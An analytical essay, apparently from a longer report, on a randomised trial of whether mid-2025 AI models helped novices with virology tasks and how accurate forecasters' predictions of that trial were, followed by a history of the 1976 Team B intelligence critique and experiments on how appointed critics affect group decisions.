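| Everyone, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the least accurate. Their largest mistake was about novices without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual rate. Their median forecast for novices with AI was only ten points higher. Perhaps people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. A panel of virologists could therefore exaggerate the danger from beginners without exaggerating how much AI adds to it.

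The ranking of the groups is uncertain, because only 17 virologists took part and the gap between them and everyone else was not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the three groups stayed in the same order in more than 75% of cases, which leaves a fair chance that another sample would rank them differently. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did, but nobody yet knows which group was more accurate. An organiser has good reason to invite some skilled generalist forecasters, but not to exclude virologists.

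### What the trial settled

A week of discussion among the Munich participants might not have settled whether practical skill would still hold attackers back. People in such a discussion rely on their beliefs about how beginners behave, and if they have all made the same mistake, talking will only make them more confident. Active Site's trial measured how beginners actually performed. It assigned AI access at random and gave both groups the same tasks and materials, so it could also separate what AI contributed from what people would have managed without it.

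With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better. AI could therefore have nearly doubled the novices' success rate without the trial detecting it. But the trial does rule out the jump that most forecasters expected. If 27% of people with AI could complete the tasks, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 would be far below one in 10,000. Even the superforecasters' forecast of 16% fits the result badly.

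It also changes how to read the troubleshooting test. An AI model of the same generation had matched top virologists on questions about experiments, yet such models did not visibly help beginners carry them out. The experts in the earlier study had said that success on the test would raise the annual risk fivefold. AI had already passed the test when Parry and colleagues later surveyed their own forecasters, but the median estimate for a similarly defined outbreak was again 0.3%. This was a different group, and some members may not have known about the test. Still, the repeated estimate suggests that a test score was a poor measure of the danger the experts had in mind.

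The trial did much less to settle how likely an outbreak is. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the original estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. That range was much narrower in the second survey, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, so nobody can tell how much they learned from the trial and how much they moved towards the group.

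Most of that disagreement must concern things the trial did not measure, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic and how often laboratories have accidents, which the definition of a human-caused outbreak included. The trial also provides little evidence about trained scientists, like the attackers in the Munich scenario, because AI may help them in ways that a beginner could not use.

The main limitation is that the trial tested models from mid-2025. AI companies have since released much more capable ones, and nobody has published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Newer models might be better at explaining a failed step or spotting a mistake in a photograph, and the success rate could rise quickly. It could also stay low if the main difficulty is manual skill. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if somebody repeated the trial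 in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts imply slow progress, which the experts in the earlier study had also expected on the troubleshooting test. The forecasters said that if a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they would roughly double their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, to 0.7%.

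## Team B and the experiments on appointed critics

In 1976 the US government let a group of outside specialists, known as Team B, challenge its intelligence estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. Team B worked from the same secret evidence as the official analysts and reached far more alarming conclusions. The CIA has since declassified Team B's report, so anyone can compare the critics' claims with what happened.

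### Who chose the critics

Every year the CIA and the other intelligence agencies wrote a National Intelligence Estimate of Soviet forces for intercontinental war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought these estimates understated Soviet progress. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board's chairman asked President Ford in August 1975 to authorise a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the director of central intelligence, suggested that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. George Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed.

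There were three B teams. One studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, one studied Soviet air defences, and the third, the one people usually mean by "Team B", studied what Soviet leaders were trying to achieve. Members of the advisory board helped to pick all three, so the people who already believed the estimates were wrong had a large say in who would check them.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team on Soviet strategic objectives. At its first meeting, on 18 August, he hoped to recruit the veteran arms negotiator Paul Nitze, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Nitze joined, bringing the team to ten: Pipes, four associates and five advisers. The members included three generals, two of them retired, and Paul Wolfowitz of the US arms control agency. The team's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives*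 (1976), openly describes the members selected as experienced analysts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

The question Team B was given was just as one-sided. It had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates implied and, if so, why the estimates had gone wrong. Because able people can make a good case for most things, a neutral sponsor would have asked which account of Soviet aims fitted the evidence better, or commissioned a second team to argue that the estimates were too alarming.

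The team had twelve weeks to absorb a vast amount of material, and some members had less time than that. Its briefers included the chief of Air Force intelligence, who already thought the estimates were too mild, but also Sherman Kent, who had run the CIA's estimating board for years. Pipes and his colleagues admitted that they had too little time and that their report had flaws as a result.

### What Team B claimed

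Team B mainly criticized the method behind the estimates, which relied on "hard" data such as satellite photographs and intercepted signals. These data show what weapons a country has but not what it wants them for. Team B argued that American analysts had filled the gap by assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did, an error that intelligence officers call mirror-imaging. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. Team B turned to "soft" data, including Soviet history, military writings and leaders' speeches. It concluded that Moscow wanted superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war, and that the Soviet threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

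Team B then applied this view to ten Soviet programmes. In the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff compared many of the team's claims with the later record.

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984, with a possible role against the US | 235 by 1984, trained and deployed for targets in Europe and Asia |
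| Mobile missiles | The SS-16, which could reach the US, would "continue apace"; Moscow could convert the shorter-range SS-20 to match it | Moscow deployed no SS-16s and converted no SS-20s |
| Finding submarines without sound | Moscow might already have working systems | The threat did not arise |
| Civil defence | Moscow could reach its goal of holding losses in a nuclear war to an acceptable level | CIA studies put immediate deaths at 15 million even with full sheltering and evacuation, and 85 million with little or no preparation |
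| The economy | Civilian needs were unlikely to limit strategic forces in the foreseeable future | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and did not raise it for nine years |

The civil defence row compares two estimates, because no war tested either of them. The other rows describe what the Soviet Union did, and all the errors exaggerate the danger. Team B suggested that Moscow might soon feel strong enough for direct military challenges to the West, but ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was urging radical disarmament.

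The submarine claim shows how the team reasoned when it had no evidence. American missile submarines were hard to find, and the official estimate was that the Soviets were unlikely to be able to find them within ten years. Team B noted that the Soviets had spent heavily on detection methods that do not rely on sound, and found it "difficult to understand" why no system had appeared. It then suggested that some such systems might already be in service. By that reasoning, the absence of any visible system could not count as evidence that the Soviet research had failed.

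Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA and on the SALT arms talks, which several of Team B's supporters wanted to stop, so he was not a neutral judge either. He also treats some warnings as forecasts. Team B was right that the estimates did not discuss converting the SS-20, although everyone in the intelligence agencies agreed the conversion was feasible. The omission was worth pointing out even though Moscow never made the conversion. The forecasts in the table, however, did badly.

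### The case for Team B

The official estimates had made large mistakes of their own. In 1966 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 800 to 1,200 intercontinental missile launchers by the middle of 1976, and the actual number was 1,601. For several years they also said that Moscow did not aim to match the American total. Even Garthoff finds it hard to understand why they were so slow to see that it did. The agencies had misjudged the cost too. A source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported a figure twice the American estimate. (A bigger bill doesn't by itself mean more weapons, since the money may buy less than analysts supposed.)

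Two senators defended the exercise when the Senate committee criticised it. Daniel Patrick Moynihan said the purpose was to learn why the estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. He argued that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used sceptics of the "missile gap", the mistaken belief that Moscow was ahead in missiles. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to say which side was right about the Soviet Union, and said you can't judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate.

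Wallop was right about that, and Moynihan similarly proposed judging each line of argument by how well it predicted and explained events. By that standard, the 1960s estimates failed on missile numbers, and Team B then failed on most of its specific forecasts. Moynihan also observed that Team B's view had gone from "heresy to respectability" in about a year, which is evidence of its influence but little evidence that it was true.

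The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft review written that February by the agencies' own staff, is perhaps the fairest early assessment. The reviewers wrote that Team B's alternative was "asserted, not documented". Yet after rereading estimates back to 1960, they upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. Under Khrushchev, Soviet planners had considered a doctrine close to the American one, but they dropped it in the mid-1960s, and analysts could have seen this in material they already held. The reviewers also found that only about half of the comparisons between US and Soviet strength in several recent estimates had reasonable support. They rejected the charge that analysts had bent their conclusions to suit policy.

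So Team B was largely right about a flaw in the method, but wrong about much of what a better method would find. This was partly because it was correcting the errors of the previous decade just as the official analysts had begun to err in the other direction. The worst underestimates of missile numbers dated from 1963 to 1968, whereas by Garthoff's account every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast Moscow was modernising its forces.

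Team B still has defenders. Ten years after the exercise, Pipes's *Team B* presented it as part of the story of how American leaders abandoned the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of the report and argues that some of the analytical pitfalls it described still distort US assessments. This is plausible, because analysts are always tempted to mirror-image, or assume that an adversary thinks as they do. But avoiding that bias doesn't justify adopting the opposite one. Pavel Podvig argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that even if the Soviets had been able to destroy American missiles in their silos, Moscow would probably have gained nothing politically, because the outcome of an attack was so uncertain and the US had other forces to retaliate with.

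### What the Senate committee objected to

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought outside review was a good idea, but that the make-up of the team on objectives had "predetermined" the outcome. Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the official side included more than one camp, since the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department.

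The two technical teams got on better with the official analysts, and the committee found those discussions the most rewarding. More data can settle questions about missile accuracy. Even so, Garthoff reports that Team B overestimated the accuracy of two of the main Soviet missiles. The official estimates contained the same error from 1977 to 1980, after tests went better than analysts had expected, and nobody realised it until 1983.

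The committee also complained that the team on objectives had strayed from its task. The advisory board and the director of central intelligence had agreed that the team would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but it spent much of its effort attacking earlier estimates. The laboratory research likewise treats attacking a plan and building a rival to it as different methods.

### Experiments with appointed critics

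Team B was a single case with no comparison group, but researchers in management and psychology have run experiments in which some groups get a critic and others don't. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared three methods of working on a company's strategy, with each small group of business students using one. In devil's advocacy, some members attack a plan and don't have to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, some members build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. In the consensus method, everyone talks until they agree.

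Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both produced better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry was the better of the two at bringing out sound assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to work together again and more ready to accept the decision. This matters for a workshop that has to produce a good policy that departments are willing to carry out.

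Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, pooled the earlier experiments. Devil's advocacy worked better than the usual alternative of giving people only an expert's recommendation, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less consistent. Criticizing a plan therefore seems to help even when the critic offers no replacement, so a red team with only one day may still be useful.

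Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared assigned critics with sincere dissenters in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, in all three versions of the role that were tested. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. Perhaps listeners discount an objection when they know that somebody was told to make it. An organiser who asks a loyal official to "play the sceptic" may therefore gain little.

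Later experiments support the same conclusion. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option. In 2006 Schulz-Hardt and other colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hiring decision in which they could identify the best candidate only by pooling what each member knew. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong choice hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that disagreed at the start did significantly better, even when no member had started with the right choice.

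That last result is the best experimental argument for Team B, because it means a mistaken critic can still improve a decision. But the people in those groups disagreed face to face, and the disagreement helped mainly by making them discuss the case more intensively. Team B's members were sincere, but they were chosen because they agreed with one another. The two sides wrote separately, with only occasional contact, and met formally three times after completing their first drafts. The committee found little give-and-take between them on the broad question of Soviet aims.

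#### From students to officials

The main weakness of this research may be that its tasks differ from the work of senior officials. An experiment takes a few hours, and the organisers either know the right answer or have judges rate the groups' proposals, rather than waiting ten years to see whether a strategy worked. Business students also know less than senior officials, but this seems less serious, because Schweiger and Sandberg, with Paula Rechner, ran a similar comparison on managers in 1989 and the two conflict methods again beat consensus.

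The people in an experiment also have little to lose, since a student who attacks a plan will not need its author's support for a promotion or a budget. In most of these studies, the group that hears the criticism also makes the decision, whereas in government the sponsor decides without the critics. The experiments give good reason to think that organised criticism brings out assumptions a friendly discussion would miss, and that sincere critics do this better than people assigned to play the role. They don't show how much a minister would change a draft as a result, and it would be a mistake to assume that the effect would be the same size in a meeting of generals and diplomats.

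### Ten critics with one blind spot

A little arithmetic shows why the choice of critics can matter more than their number. All the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose a draft policy has one serious flaw and that each of ten critics has a 20% chance of spotting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot that all ten share, perhaps because they trained in the same field or because one person picked them for their opinions. In that case none of them will see it. The chance of finding the flaw falls to

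0.7 × 0.89 = 0.62

Adding critics of the same kind can't raise this above 70%, because they can't find the other 30%. The table shows how different changes to the panel affect the result.

| Panel | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ten critics with no shared blind spot | 89% |
| Ten similar critics | 62% |
| Twenty similar critics | 69% |
| Ten similar critics and one outsider without the blind spot | 70% |
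| Two groups of five, each with its own separate 30% blind spot | 72% |

Adding one outsider helps slightly more than adding ten critics of the usual kind, even though the outsider is no more skilled than they are. Dividing the same number of places between two professions helps even more. The ten members of Team B could see the official analysts' blind spot about Soviet thinking because they did not share it. But they had their own blind spot about the limits of Soviet power, and a few specialists on the Soviet economy might have been more useful than another general.

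The calculation includes only the real flaws that critics find, but each extra critic also raises some false alarms. False alarms were Team B's main weakness. Panelists who share an outlook are likely to raise the same ones, so agreement among ten of them about a danger may be no stronger evidence than one person's opinion.

### Why critics keep quiet

Spotting a flaw doesn't help if the critic doesn't report it. If each of the ten similar critics reports only half the flaws they spot, each critic's 20% chance of spotting the flaw becomes a 10% chance of reporting it, and the panel's chance of reporting it drops from 62% to 46%. Rank, departmental interests and secrecy can all keep critics silent, and the history of the Soviet estimates has examples of each.

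#### Rank

The intelligence agencies sent relatively junior specialists to debate Team B's famous and articulate members, and the Senate committee listed this mismatch among the faults of the exercise. Hart believed it had "intimidated and stifled" more balanced views. This was partly a guess, since he couldn't know what people had left unsaid, but an analyst in her twenties who contradicts a retired general about Soviet strategy takes a risk that the general does not.

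Pressure from above is easier to document. In 1969 the analysts judged that a new version of a large Soviet missile did not carry several separately aimed warheads, although the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had recently suggested in public that it did. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, asked the director of central intelligence to "clarify" the passage. The analysts revised the wording but kept the finding, and within a year or so everyone accepted that they had been right.

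A few months later Laird objected, through an aide, to a paragraph in the next draft that said Moscow would not find it feasible to gain the ability to attack the US without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The director deleted it. The State Department's intelligence bureau then used its right to formal dissent to restore the passage despite the cabinet member's objection. That right didn't guarantee that anyone would read a dissent, and Wallop complained that for years the estimates had confined hawkish dissents to "little footnotes".

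#### Departmental interest

In the 1976 estimate, the intelligence chiefs of the armed services all took a darker view of Soviet aims than the CIA, and the Air Force's view was the darkest. They may have been sincere, but their services stood to gain from larger defence budgets. Team B suspected a bias in the opposite direction. It noticed that official judgements about whether Moscow could afford missile defences had shifted between 1967 and 1972 along with the American debate over them. It also wondered whether confidence in the safety of American submarines reflected a wish to protect the submarine missile programme.

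The evidence for these suspicions was circumstantial, and the 1977 reviewers blamed weak analysis for the errors about Soviet missile numbers. Their review gives a clearer example of how departments' preferences can keep a subject from being studied. In the 1970s the agencies made few attempts at an overall estimate of Soviet military aims, mainly because hardly anyone asked for one. The Defense Department seemed content with estimates of each force, and the State Department and the National Security Council staff were not interested in the agencies' views on Soviet policy. The question that might have led analysts to object never reached them, so nobody had to suppress an objection.

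The sponsor of an AI policy workshop could guard against this by letting each department add one question to the agenda and publishing the list.

#### Classification

Secrecy kept evidence even from critics who held clearances. Team B complained that the Navy strictly controlled much of the material on Soviet submarine detection, though it conceded that the Navy had valid operational reasons. The team asked for a full review by neutral scientists and said that until then nobody could forecast Soviet success with any assurance. The request was sensible, though odd given the team's own speculation that Moscow might already have working systems. Team B also noted that reports from sensitive human sources often went to so few people that the reports played little part in the estimates.

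Secrecy then kept outsiders from checking the critics. Somebody leaked Team B's conclusions to the press, where they appeared in what the committee called "garbled and one-sided form". The New York Times published a claim that the team had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees", which the committee said was false. Analysts who could have corrected the story were bound by the rules not to discuss the evidence, so the leaker was able to shape public opinion without a reply from them.

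Hart proposed that the director of central intelligence regularly review the estimates and release whatever was safe, so that public debate would not depend on leaks. Decades later, Garthoff used the declassified papers to check Team B's bomber estimate against the actual number. Outsiders cannot check the Gladstone AI workshops in the same way because the participants' objections remain unpublished.
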